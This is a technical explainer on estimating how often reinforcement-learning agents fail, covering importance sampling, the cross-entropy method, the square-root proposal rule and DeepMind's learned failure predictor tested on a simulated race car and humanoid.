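# Estimating Rare Failures of Reinforcement-Learning Agents with Learned Failure Predictors and Importance Sampling

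## Why rare failures are costly to measure, and how importance sampling helps

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Anyone putting such an agent in charge of a car, an aircraft or a robot needs to know how often it will fail. The most direct way to measure this is to run the agent many times and count the failures, but a well-trained agent may fail so seldom that this takes more resources than training it did. Importance sampling, an older statistical technique, can reduce the number of runs needed by testing mostly where failures are likely, then reweighting the results to describe normal operation. A newer addition is the failure predictor, a learned function that scores how likely the agent is to fail from a given situation and so helps choose the tests.

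In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a 2018 paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested two simulated agents, one that drives a race car and one that keeps a humanoid body standing. A rollout is one run of the agent from a starting situation to the end of the episode. The tester can choose the starting situation, called the initial condition, which is the shape of the track for the driver and the pose of the joints for the humanoid. The tester can neither choose nor observe other things that vary during a rollout, such as the agent's random choices. At the end, the tester records whether the agent failed, meaning that the car hit a wall or the humanoid's head dropped below 0.7 metres. The failure probability, p, is the chance that the agent fails in a rollout when initial conditions occur at their natural frequency.

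### The cost of plain sampling

Plain sampling, also known as vanilla Monte Carlo, draws initial conditions at their natural frequency, runs the agent on each, and divides the number of failures by the number of rollouts, n. The estimate is right on average but can vary widely relative to the true failure probability, p. Each rollout scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1−p). Dividing this by p² gives (1−p)/p, or roughly 1/p when failures are rare. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, use this ratio to measure how hard a rare event is to estimate, since the number of runs needed for a given relative accuracy grows in proportion to it.

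Estimating a failure probability p by averaging over n rollouts gives a relative standard error of about 1/√(np). Owen (2018), in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, shows that a 10% error takes about 100/p runs. DeepMind's median humanoid agent failed once in 110,000 rollouts, so estimating its failure rate with a 10% error would take about 11 million rollouts, while training had used fewer than 300,000. For a one-in-a-million event and a 1% error, Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, calculate that ten billion samples are needed.

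Even seeing one failure is expensive. The chance that n rollouts all succeed is (1−p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) for small p. To push it down to 5%, np must reach about 3, and with p = 1/110,000 that means some 330,000 rollouts. A tester who stopped at 10,000 would see no failure at all nine times in ten. (An appendix to the DeepMind paper puts the chance of seeing nothing after 2/p rollouts above one half. The formula gives e^(−2), about 14%.)

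By the same arithmetic, if n rollouts produce no failure, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure probability p is below about 3/n. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The car is worth deploying only if it crashes less than once per 100 million miles, and to show this with 95% confidence, the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without a crash.

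### Three different tasks

Testers look for failures for different reasons, and a method that serves one purpose may be useless for another. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. It defines them using disturbances, which are random inputs to a system during a run, such as wind or sensor noise, but the definitions also apply to initial conditions.

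- **Falsification:** find any input that makes the system fail.
- **Most-likely-failure analysis:** among all inputs that make it fail, find the one with the highest natural probability.
- **Failure probability estimation:** compute the total probability of failing, over all inputs.

A developer looking for a bug needs only falsification, which is the search for any one failure, and can keep testing whichever situation looks worst. Estimating the failure probability p requires tests from every region in which the agent fails. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, note that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, which leaves the number of other failures unknown. Finding the most likely failure is not enough to estimate p either, because many less likely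 failures may together contribute more to it.

Methods for estimating failure probability can be used to find a failure or identify the most likely one, and this works better than using those methods for estimation. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) argue that a good estimator performs all three tasks, because it collects a sample of failures from which the tester can pick the most probable. This holds to the extent that the sample covers all the failing regions, and a developer who wanted only one bug will have run more tests than necessary.

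### Reweighting the tests

Write P(x) for the natural probability of initial condition x and f(x) for the agent's chance of failing from it. Let Q(x) be the proposal distribution, the one from which the tester actually draws. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) gives the importance-sampling identity:

p = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) · (P(x)/Q(x)) · f(x)

The ratio w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) is the importance weight. The right-hand side is an average over draws from Q, so the tester can estimate it by drawing n initial conditions from Q, running the agent on each, adding up the weights of the rollouts that failed, and dividing by n. An initial condition that is 500 times as likely under Q as under P has a weight of 1/500.

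To illustrate the gain, suppose one track in a thousand is hard, and the agent crashes on one hard track in a hundred and never on the others. Its overall crash probability, p, is then 1 in 100,000. The tester runs half the rollouts on hard tracks and half on the others.

| | Ordinary tracks | Hard tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Natural share, P | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Share of tests, Q | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Importance weight, P/Q | 1.998 | 0.002 |
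| Chance of failure, f | 0 | 0.01 |

Of 10,000 rollouts, 5,000 take place on hard tracks and about 50 end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.002, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate. The relative variance per rollout falls from about 100,000 to about 200, so plain sampling would need about five million rollouts to reach the same precision.

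If the agent also crashes on one in a million ordinary tracks, the true p rises by only a tenth, but the saving shrinks from 500-fold to between five- and sixfold. In 5,000 ordinary rollouts the tester will almost never see such a crash, and the estimate will be about 9% too low. If one does occur, its weight of nearly 2 makes the estimate about 19 times too high. A few failures in a region that the proposal does not oversample can therefore dominate the variance.

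The identity holds only if Q(x) is above zero wherever P(x)f(x) is. This support condition means that every situation in which the agent can fail must have some chance of being drawn. In the second version of the example, a tester who never drew ordinary tracks would violate the condition, and the estimate would settle on a value 9% too low, however many rollouts were run. To be safe, Owen recommends making Q positive wherever P is, so that the tester doesn't need to know where failures lie. Meeting the condition makes the estimate right on average over many repetitions, but any single estimate can still be inaccurate and look sound.

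### The perfect proposal

Suppose the track alone determines whether the agent crashes. The best proposal then draws only tracks that cause a crash, in proportion to their natural probability: Q(x) = P(x)/p on those tracks and zero elsewhere. Every rollout ends in a crash, and every weight equals P(x)/Q(x) = p. The estimate therefore has zero variance, and de Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005) point out in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* that one sample would be enough.

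Testers cannot use this proposal directly, because writing it down requires knowing every fatal track and the value of p. Owen calls it "perfect, but unattainable", and Delecki and colleagues call learning it a chicken-and-egg problem. It is still a target, since a good proposal resembles the natural distribution restricted to failures. Practical methods differ mainly in the source of their information about that restricted distribution.

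When an agent crashes on only some runs of the same track, no proposal can reduce the variance to zero, because the outcome is still random after the tester chooses the track. The best proposal also takes a different form, a square-root rule that DeepMind's method uses.

### Checking and capping the weights

When the weights are uneven, a few tests dominate the estimate and the rest contribute little. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which equals n when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. Owen gives the example of a software project with ten tasks that takes 18 days on average, and estimates how often it takes more than 70. A proposal that quadrupled the mean length of every task made long projects common, but 10,000 simulated projects had an effective sample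 size of only 4.9, and one of them carried 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four tasks on the critical path, those whose delay holds up the whole project, gave an effective sample size of about 7,470 from 200,000 simulations and a variance some 1,200 times lower than under plain sampling.

The effective sample size can be misleading for failure rates because it doesn't depend on which tests failed. In the track example, it is about 5,010 out of 10,000 whether or not crashes can happen on ordinary tracks, although the estimate is much worse when they can. Computing it from only the failed rollouts is more informative. Fifty crashes of equal weight give an effective sample size of 50, which corresponds to a relative error of about 14%. Adding one crash on an ordinary track lowers the effective sample size to 1.1, but the problem doesn't show up until such a crash has occurred.

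A simple precaution keeps the weights from growing without limit. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposes drawing a fixed share λ of the tests from the natural distribution and the rest from the specialised proposal Q₀:

Q(x) = λP(x) + (1−λ)Q₀(x)

Since Q(x) is never smaller than λP(x), no weight can exceed 1/λ, and the support condition holds. Hesterberg generally sets λ between 0.1 and 0.5. For a rare event, the variance is then at most about 1/λ times that of plain sampling, so a tester who sets λ = 0.1 and chooses Q₀ badly needs at most about ten times as many rollouts.

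Mixing in plain sampling adds little error when Q₀ is good. In one of Hesterberg's experiments, which estimated a 1% probability from 40 draws, the specialised proposal alone reduced the mean squared error about 36-fold compared with plain sampling. The mixture reduced it 33-fold with λ = 0.1 and 19-fold with λ = 0.5. The same experiment supports dividing by n, as above, when the target is a small probability. The common alternative of dividing by the sum of the weights gave a larger error than plain sampling when the specialised proposal was used alone.

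The mixture does not help the tester find failures that Q₀ overlooks. In those regions, the tester is doing plain sampling with a fraction λ of the budget.

### Approaching a rare event by thresholds

The cross-entropy method is a standard way to build a proposal without knowing in advance where failures lie. It needs a numerical score for each run, with failure defined as a score above some threshold. de Boer and colleagues demonstrate it on a small network of five links with random lengths, where the rare event is a shortest route of length 2 or more. The procedure runs as follows:

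1. Draw 1,000 networks from the current proposal, which at the start is the natural distribution, and score each one.
2. Set a temporary threshold at the score that the top 10% reach.
3. Refit the proposal to the draws above that threshold, using their importance weights.
4. Repeat until the temporary threshold reaches the real one, then draw a large final sample and compute the weighted estimate.

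In the example, the threshold rose from 0.575 to 1.032, 1.502, 1.917 and finally 2. A final sample of 100,000 draws then gave an estimated probability of 1.34 in 100,000, with a relative error of 3%. Plain sampling needed 100 million draws and about 2,000 times the computing time to reach the same precision.

When a rollout can only pass or fail, the method has no intermediate scores to guide it toward failures. There is a 99% chance that a thousand rollouts of the humanoid agent will all score 0. In that case, a threshold of 0 keeps every draw and so gives no information about failure, while a threshold of 1 keeps none and makes the refitting formula 0/0. The tester could wait until the agent had failed often enough to fit a proposal directly, but Uesato and colleagues estimate that this would take significantly more than 300,000 rollouts, so the method would no longer save any. Moss and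 colleagues also decide against the method for systems that report only success or failure.

This objection applies only where no useful score exists. For collision avoidance, Corso and colleagues list the closest distance between two vehicles as a common choice, and Delecki and colleagues use such a score to replace the binary distinction between safe and failed with a smooth function. The humanoid's fall is defined by head height, so a graded score was arguably possible there too. Uesato and colleagues did not run the comparison, and it remains unclear whether the lowest head height in a safe rollout helps predict which poses lead to a fall. They keep the threshold unchanged and make failures common by learning from versions of the agent that fall more often.

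## DeepMind's failure predictor: learning from weaker versions of the agent

Training produces many weaker versions of an agent before the finished one, and the logs show which initial conditions each version faced and whether it failed. Uesato and colleagues fit a classifier to these logs to predict the chance of failure from any initial condition, then use the predictions to decide where to test the finished agent. They call this predictor the AVF, short for "adversarial value function" in an earlier workshop version of the paper. Scoring an initial condition takes almost no computation compared with a rollout, so a tester can screen thousands of them for each one they run the agent from.

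DeepMind's humanoid agent falls too rarely for its own rollouts to supply enough examples to train a failure predictor. By contrast, *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a risk model for robots on rollouts of the agent under test.

### What the logs contain

Each logged rollout records the initial condition x, a description θ of the agent that ran, and the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. θ consists of two numbers, the fraction of training iterations completed and the amount of random noise added to the agent's actions, as a fraction of the maximum. Agents are normally trained with such noise so that they try unfamiliar actions and find better ones. The DeepMind team trained the humanoid with many copies running in parallel, at noise levels (standard deviations) spread evenly from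 0 to 0.4. To get predictions for a fully trained agent running without noise, the tester sets θ to (1, 0).

The team discarded the episodes from early in training, when the agents failed very often, and kept the last 150,000 episodes for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid. This makes sense because when an agent falls from almost every pose, its falls give little information about which poses are hard.

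The driving logs also differ from the tests in two ways. First, the team trained the driver on tracks with sharper turns than those used in testing, to make it more reliable. This should do little harm, because the AVF predicts failure for a given track, and a different mix of tracks changes how much data there is on each kind of track but not how often the agent crashes on it. Second, the driver chose actions at random according to its own probabilities during training, but always took the most likely action in testing, which roughly halved its failure rate. The logged drivers were therefore weaker than the tested one even at the end of training.

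### A small network and a memory of past falls

For driving, the initial condition is 12 numbers that give the positions and curvatures of points along the track. The classifier is a neural network with four layers of 32 units. It takes the track and a description of the agent as inputs, and a sigmoid function turns its output into a probability. Training it took 4.5 minutes on one graphics processor.

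The best humanoid agents fell so rarely that Uesato and colleagues chose a model that makes better use of a few failures. They simplified a design from *Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017), which describes an agent that learns video games by storing its experiences and looking up similar ones. Pritzel and colleagues gave the agent this memory partly because ordinary networks learn poorly when one kind of outcome is much rarer than the other.

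The humanoid predictor works by comparing a new pose with logged ones. A one-layer network first converts each input into 16 numbers, so that distances between inputs can reflect how similar they are for predicting falls. The model then finds the 32 nearest logged examples and gives each a weight wᵢ, which is 1 for an identical example and shrinks towards 0 with distance. The predicted chance of failure, written f̂ to distinguish it from the true chance f, is

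f̂(x) = (b + sum of wᵢ over neighbours that failed) / (2b + sum of all wᵢ)

The number b is a pseudocount that the model learns along with its other parameters. It works like adding b imaginary failures and b imaginary successes to every lookup. If all 32 neighbours are close and safe, the prediction is small but never falls below b/(2b+32). If every neighbour is far away, the weights are close to 0 and the prediction moves towards one half.

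Pritzel and colleagues used no pseudocount. They divided the weights by their sum, and noted that a Gaussian weighting decreases so quickly with distance that the closest neighbour would then determine the answer even if it was far away. They therefore chose a weighting that decreases more slowly. The humanoid predictor keeps the Gaussian weighting, and its pseudocount moves the score towards one half for unfamiliar poses. That score is very high for an agent that almost never falls, so a tester will try these poses early. This is sensible, but it wastes rollouts if the poses turn out to be safe.

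Training this model took longer, 50 minutes according to the workshop paper's appendix and 70 according to its main text. The team chose the number of network layers for driving and the number of neighbours for the humanoid by checking predictions on held-out training-time data. They did not use test results, which a real tester would not have yet. Checking held-out data shows whether the AVF predicts failures of the logged agents, but it is weak evidence about the finished agent, which has few or no failures to check against.

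### Why weaker agents teach faster

Uesato and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple case in which the chance of failure is a product:

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ)

Here g(x) measures how hard the situation is and h(θ) how weak the agent is. If a tester runs N rollouts from one kind of pose, such as leaning backwards, about N·g·h of them end in failure, and the relative error of the estimate of g is about one over the square root of that number. An agent that fails r times as often therefore needs only 1/r as many rollouts to estimate g with the same precision. If the finished humanoid falls once in 110,000 rollouts and an earlier version once in 1,100, collecting 100 falls takes 11 million rollouts with the finished agent and 110,000 with the earlier one. The team kept 200,000 episodes, which is more than the earlier agent would need.

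An error in h does no harm, because h is the same in every situation for a given agent. Overestimating it tenfold multiplies every prediction by ten, which leaves the ranking of situations unchanged. The proposal distribution doesn't change either, because the common factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The tester needs to know how much harder some situations are than others, and can estimate this from the logs much better than how often the finished agent fails.

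Real agents may not follow the product formula, and the classifier isn't restricted to it. If early drivers crash on left turns and later ones do so less and less, the classifier can learn the trend from the training iteration and lower its scores for left turns. The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to how the agent under test fails. A failure mode, or distinct way of failing, that appears only in the finished agent won't show up in the logs.

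*BlinkMimic* (Chen, 2026) gives a reason for caution about this assumption. It trained a simulated humanoid to imitate recorded motions and found that failure statistics from the noisy training version of the agent directed practice to the wrong places, because the version meant for deployment failed in different places.

### Searching for a single failure

A tester who only wants to find a failure can draw n initial conditions at their natural frequency, run the agent from the one with the highest AVF score, and repeat this with n new draws until the agent fails. The team used n = 1,000 for driving and n = 10,000 for the humanoid, so the humanoid poses they tested typically scored in about the top ten-thousandth of all poses.

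The search depends only on the ranking of scores. With a smaller n, it relies less on that ranking and spreads the tests over more kinds of situation, which gives some protection if the AVF is wrong. The new draws in each round also keep the tester from repeatedly running one overrated situation. The team did not tune n, because a tester looking for a first failure has no earlier failures to tune it on.

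To guard against a bad predictor, Uesato and colleagues also suggest running plain sampling in parallel. If the tester alternates between the two methods, finding a failure takes at most about twice as many rollouts as the faster method would need alone.

### Estimating the failure rate

The estimator also favours high-scoring situations, but it keeps a known chance of selecting every other situation. Importance sampling normally requires the natural probability P(x) of each tested situation. The humanoid's starting poses and the tracks are both easy to sample, but neither has a usable formula for P(x). The team took about 60 million poses from 100,000 recorded runs of a separate agent, leaving out the first ten seconds of each run and all runs that ended in a fall. They made tracks by choosing random points and discarding any track that crossed itself.

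Rejection sampling gets around this by drawing situations naturally and discarding most of the low-scoring ones. The full procedure, with a budget of T rollouts and a tuning exponent α, is as follows:

1. Draw an initial condition x at its natural frequency.
2. Accept it with probability f̂(x)^α. Otherwise discard it and draw again.
3. Run the agent once from the accepted x. If it fails, add 1/f̂(x)^α to a running total S.
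4. Repeat until the agent has completed T rollouts.
5. Draw a separate and much larger set of m initial conditions at their natural frequency, and average f̂(x)^α over them. Call this average Z, the normaliser.
6. Report Z·S/T as the failure probability.

The accepted situations follow the proposal distribution Q(x) = P(x)·f̂(x)^α/Z. P(x) cancels in the importance weight P(x)/Q(x), leaving Z/f̂(x)^α. A failure in a situation where the AVF predicted a low probability of failure gets a large weight, because the tester seldom accepts such situations.

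To see that the estimate is right on average, take the expected contribution of one rollout to S:

Σ Q(x) · f(x)/f̂(x)^α = Σ P(x) · f(x)/Z = p/Z

Multiplying by Z gives the failure probability p. The AVF cancels out, so a poor AVF makes the estimate noisier without shifting its average.

The cancellation requires f̂ to be above zero wherever the agent can fail, which is the support condition. Both classifiers meet it in theory. The humanoid model's pseudocount keeps every prediction above b/(2b+32). The driving network's sigmoid output is also always above zero, but it has no fixed lower bound. If the network gave a dangerous track a score of one in a trillion, then with α = 1/2 the tester would accept that track once in a million draws, so it would almost never run the track even though the support condition holds.

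The tester must also finish training the AVF before the tests begin. If the tester retrained it on the test results and recalculated the old weights, those weights would no longer match the probabilities used to choose the situations. The draws for Z must be separate from those for S, so that the two estimates are independent and the average of their product equals the product of their averages. Finally, the natural distribution must match the conditions the agent will face. For the humanoid, the estimate applies to poses that another agent passed through without falling.

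### The square-root rule

Chance still affects the outcome after the tester has chosen the situation, so the best proposal in DeepMind's tests is Q(x) ∝ P(x)·√f(x), which makes α = 1/2 the natural choice.

The proof takes a few lines. Let C be 1 if the rollout fails and 0 if not, so that each rollout contributes U = C·P(x)/Q(x) to the estimate. The average of U is p for every proposal that meets the support condition, so the proposal with the smallest variance is the one with the smallest average of U². Since C² = C, that average is

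E[U²] = Σ Q(x) · (P(x)/Q(x))² · f(x) = Σ P(x)²·f(x)/Q(x)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that (Σ a·b)² ≤ (Σ a²)·(Σ b²) for any two lists of numbers. Put a = P(x)·√f(x)/√Q(x) and b = √Q(x). The products a·b are then P(x)·√f(x), and the b² add up to 1, so

(Σ P(x)·√f(x))² ≤ Σ P(x)²·f(x)/Q(x)

The left side doesn't depend on Q, so it is a lower bound for every proposal. The two sides are equal when a and b are proportional, which happens exactly when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)·√f(x). If f is always 0 or 1, then √f equals f, and the rule gives the perfect proposal for predictable outcomes.

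The square root keeps situations with a low chance of failure from being tested too rarely. Consider two equally common poses, one that always leads to a fall and one that does so 1% of the time. The square-root rule tests the second pose a tenth as often as the first. Testing in proportion to the chance of failure itself would test it a hundredth as often, so each fall there would carry a hundred times the weight, and these rare falls would dominate the error.

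The difference can be large. With Q(x) = P(x)·f(x)/p, the average of U² is p times the share of situations under P in which failure is possible. If every situation carries some chance of failure, this equals p, the same as under plain sampling, so the proposal does not reduce the variance even with a perfect predictor. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, gives this first-power form as the one that minimises variance. That is correct when the model always answers a given question rightly or always wrongly, but not when the same question can produce both right and wrong answers.

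*Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* (Chen and Choe, 2017) proved this rule before the DeepMind paper. It studied wind turbines, whose simulated failures depend partly on random gusts that the tester doesn't control. Its version of the rule also covers outcomes other than pass or fail, such as the cost of the damage, which DeepMind's paper leaves open. For these outcomes, the tester replaces f(x) under the square root with the average squared outcome from x.

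Cao and Choe (2018), in *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models*, present a variant for testers who can run the same situation several times. With a total of n runs, the square root in the proposal becomes

√( f(x)·(1−f(x))/n + f(x)² )

With n = 1 this is √f(x). With many runs it comes close to f(x), except where failure is rarer than about one in n. The tester then repeats the situations with a lower chance of failure more often, which averages out some of the randomness there. Unlike DeepMind's rule, this variant depends on the actual size of f as well as on the ratios between situations. Training logs give a poor estimate of the actual size.

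DeepMind added a way to learn f when the agent almost never fails. Chen and Choe learn f from a first round of ordinary test runs. For one version of their method, the best size for that round grows as n^(2/3), where n is the total number of runs. For a budget of a million runs, this suggests a first round of around 10,000, up to a constant factor. If those runs used natural poses, the humanoid would probably not fall in any of them.

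### How much a perfect predictor could save

The floor from the proof also limits the possible saving. Dividing it by p² and subtracting 1 gives the smallest possible relative variance per rollout. Suppose that all failures come from a region with natural share μ, in which the agent fails with probability q. The overall failure probability is then p = μq, and the best proposal spends every rollout in the region:

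- Plain sampling has a relative variance of 1/(μq) − 1.
- The best proposal has a relative variance of 1/q − 1.

With μ = 0.001 and q = 10%, the relative variance falls about 1,100-fold, from 9,999 to 9. An estimate with a 10% error therefore takes about 900 rollouts instead of about a million. Some variance remains because the agent fails on only one run in ten inside the region.

The saving depends mainly on how concentrated the failures are. In every row of the table below, the agent fails once in 10,000 rollouts overall.

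| Share of situations where failure is possible | Chance of failure there | Lowest relative variance per rollout | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 9 | about 1,100-fold |
| 1% | 1% | 99 | about 100-fold |
| 10% | 0.1% | 999 | about 10-fold |
| 100% | 0.01% | 9,999 | none |

In the last row every situation is equally dangerous, so there is nothing for a predictor to learn.

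A few scattered failures can also lower the limit on how much a predictor can save. The driver in the earlier example crashes on 1% of its runs on hard tracks, which make up one track in a thousand. If it never crashes elsewhere, a perfect predictor can cut the number of rollouts needed by a factor of about 1,000. If it also crashes once in a million runs on ordinary tracks, no predictor can cut that number by more than a factor of about nine. The best proposal then puts 91% of the rollouts on ordinary tracks, where very few of them end in a crash.

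These figures count only rollouts. In the example with 900 rollouts, the tester accepts about one situation in 3,200, so it must draw and score nearly 3 million. Estimating the normaliser Z to within 1% takes about 10 million more. A small network can handle this easily, provided that situations are also quick to generate. It would be much harder if each initial condition had to come from a slow simulation or a physical set-up.

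### Adjusting for a predictor that is wrong

The square-root rule assumes that the AVF is accurate. Uesato and colleagues note that learning from weaker agents tends to make it overestimate the chance of failure. They suggest trying an exponent α above 1/2 if the predictions are too high and below 1/2 if they are too low.

A uniform overestimate cancels out, so the exponent matters only when the error is uneven. A typical case is a predictor that is accurate in dangerous situations but overestimates the risk in safe ones, so its scores for the two differ too little. The humanoid model's pseudocount can produce this error. Suppose b is 0.01, so that even the safest pose scores about 0.0003. Suppose also that all falls come from 0.1% of poses, where the agent falls 10% of the time and the AVF correctly predicts 10%. Each safe pose scores low, but there are a thousand times as many of them,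 so together they can take up most of the tests.

| Exponent α | Share of tests on dangerous poses | Saving over plain sampling | Weight of a fall from a supposedly safe pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8% | about 18-fold | 1.0 |
| 1 | 24% | about 250-fold | 1.3 |
| 2 | 99% | about 1,100-fold | 104 |

Raising α to 2 recovers nearly all of the possible saving, but only because the low-scoring poses in this example are safe. The tester would rarely try these poses, so if the agent could fall from some of them, one such fall in 10,000 rollouts would add about one percentage point to the estimated failure rate, a hundred times the true rate in the example. With α = 1/2, the same fall would count about as much as it would under plain sampling.

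## What the DeepMind method saved on simulated driving and a humanoid

In the 2018 tests by Uesato and colleagues, the AVF cut the number of rollouts needed to find a first failure by a factor of hundreds for the simulated driver and thousands for the humanoid. The reduction was much smaller for estimating the failure rate, and it also shrinks when training the predictor is counted.

### The two agents

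The driver races alone in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. At each step it receives 15 numbers describing its position, its velocity and the nearby track, and it earns a reward proportional to its speed along the centre line. A rollout lasts at most 3,600 steps. The humanoid has 21 joints and is simulated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. It starts from a standing pose, earns a reward proportional to its head height, and must stay upright for up to 1,000 steps.

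The method is meant for rare failures, so the team worked to make both agents more reliable. Training on tracks with sharper turns cut the driver's crash rate about 20-fold. Adding 1,000 demonstrations from another agent cut the humanoid's falls about fourfold. The median driver still crashed once in 1,000 rollouts, so the humanoid is the better test of the method on rare failures.

### Finding a first failure

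The team compared three ways of searching for a failure, using five agents in each domain. The table gives the median number of rollouts needed to find a failure, with the range in brackets.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| AVF search | 5 (3 to 11) | 33 (19 to 56) |
| Plain sampling | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) |
| Replaying training failures | found none | 10,000 (9,000 to 220,000) |
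| Saving of AVF search over plain sampling | 198-fold (65 to 250) | 3,100-fold (2,100 to 3,800) |

These figures are long-run averages for each agent. The team ran 5 million rollouts per agent with plain sampling and 20,000 with AVF search, then divided each total by the number of failures found. A single search could take more or fewer rollouts than the average.

From each training run, the team tested the humanoid version that an AVF-based estimate rated most reliable, rather than simply taking the final one. This selection is unlikely to favour AVF search, because the chosen versions rarely fell in AVF-guided tests.

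The replay method needs no predictor. It reruns the agent from the initial conditions that caused failures during training, starting with the least noisy copy of the agent and its most recent failures. On the humanoid it was about 11 times as fast as plain sampling in the median case, but 300 times slower than AVF search. It found no failure in one of the five humanoid runs and none in any driving run.

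Replay can miss failures because it tests only a fixed list of situations logged while the agent was still learning. The finished agent may handle all of them and still fail in similar ones. The finished driver completed the sharper training tracks where earlier versions had crashed, but still crashed on some of the easier test tracks. The AVF learns from the same crashes, but it can also score tracks that no agent has driven.

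Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, show that a list of failures recorded during training can go out of date. They reran a finished humanoid agent from 10,658 starting poses in its training log. It succeeded from 439 poses where the log recorded a failure, and failed from 406 where the log recorded a success. Since it failed from about 700 poses in total, replaying only the logged failures would have missed more than half of them. Replay can still be worth trying when failures are common. On a simulated parking task, it triggered more failures than the search tool from Biagiola and Tonella's (2023) *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*.

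An independent test also found that AVF search needed far fewer rollouts than plain sampling to find a failure. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, trained an agent to brake a simulated car before it hit an obstacle. When only the car's initial speed varied, AVF search took 6 rollouts per failure on average, against 10,738 for plain sampling. This was an easy case, since a tester could have guessed that high speeds were dangerous. Adding a patch of road with varying friction, size and location raised the averages to 36 and 22,252.

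### From one failure to a failure rate

Uesato and colleagues counted an estimate as accurate if it was within a factor of 3 of the true failure rate. Under this loose standard, if an agent fails once in 110,000 rollouts, any estimate between one in 330,000 and about one in 37,000 is accurate. They repeated each estimate many times to find how many rollouts it took for 95% of the results to be accurate.

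| | AVF estimator | Plain sampling | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 750 | 11,000 | about 15-fold |
| Humanoid | 15,000 | 510,000 | 34-fold |

The AVF estimator also did much better when the team changed the tolerance to a factor of 2 or 5.

A short calculation gives roughly the 510,000 rollouts reported for plain sampling on the humanoid. If a tester expects 4.75 failures, the main risk is seeing one or none, which has a 5% chance and would make the estimate more than three times too low. At one failure in 110,000 rollouts, expecting 4.75 failures takes about 520,000 rollouts. For driving, the same calculation implies a crash rate of about one in 2,300. The driver in this test was therefore probably more reliable than the median driver in the search test, so the savings in the two driving tests are not strictly comparable.

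The AVF reduces the number of rollouts less for estimation than for search, because an estimate has to account for all failures, while a search can stop at the first. On the humanoid, plain sampling needs 110,000 rollouts to find a failure and 510,000 to produce an estimate, about five times as many. With the AVF, finding a failure takes 33 rollouts and producing an estimate takes 15,000, about 450 times as many. AVF search can use every rollout on the poses with the highest scores, but the estimator also has to test poses with lower scores, where the agent falls less often.

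We can roughly estimate from the search results how many failures lie outside the highest-scoring situations. On the humanoid, AVF search tests roughly the top ten-thousandth of poses, and one test in 33 ends in a fall. That region therefore contributes about 1/10,000 × 1/33, or one fall in 330,000 natural rollouts, which is a third of the humanoid's overall rate of one in 110,000. The team also tried screening ten times fewer and ten times more candidates, and the last column below shows the same calculation for each.

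| | Candidates screened per rollout | Median rollouts to a failure | Approximate share of all failures in the region searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 100 | 23 | 43% |
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 20% |
| Driving | 10,000 | 3 | 3% |
| Humanoid | 1,000 | 173 | 64% |
| Humanoid | 10,000 | 33 | 33% |
| Humanoid | 100,000 | 11 | 10% |

Screening more candidates finds a first failure sooner but covers a smaller share of all failures. The thousandth of humanoid poses with the highest predicted risk accounts for only about two thirds of the falls, so a failure-rate estimate based only on those poses would be about a third too low.

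### Counting the other costs

The rollout counts leave out the training logs, the time spent training the predictor and the time spent scoring candidates.

The DeepMind team didn't have to run extra episodes to get the logs, because they came from training the agent. An outside tester who has only the finished agent would have to produce weaker agents and run them. The logs contain 150,000 driving episodes and 200,000 humanoid episodes, in both cases more than plain sampling needs to find a first failure. When estimating the failure probability, having to collect the 200,000 humanoid episodes would cut the saving from 34-fold to about 2.4-fold. For driving, the method would need about 14 times as many episodes as plain sampling. A smaller log may be enough for a simple task. Vardhan and Sztipanovits used only the last 300 training episodes for the easier version of their braking task.

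The time needed to train the predictor matters most for search. Plain sampling took 77 hours to find one humanoid failure, while AVF search took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, a 61-fold speedup. The appendix gives the training time as 50 minutes, which would make the speedup about 82-fold. For driving, the speedup was 27-fold, including about 5 minutes of training.

Scoring a candidate is fast, but scoring many of them adds to the search time. The 77 hours work out at about 2.5 seconds per rollout, so 33 rollouts should take less than a minute and a half. Most of the six minutes probably went on scoring some 330,000 candidate poses. If so, screening 100,000 candidates per rollout would reduce the number of rollouts but make the search take longer.

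Training the predictor adds little to the total time needed for estimation. It takes seventy minutes, long enough to run about 1,700 humanoid rollouts. Including it lowers the saving from 34-fold to about 30-fold, before counting the time needed for scoring.

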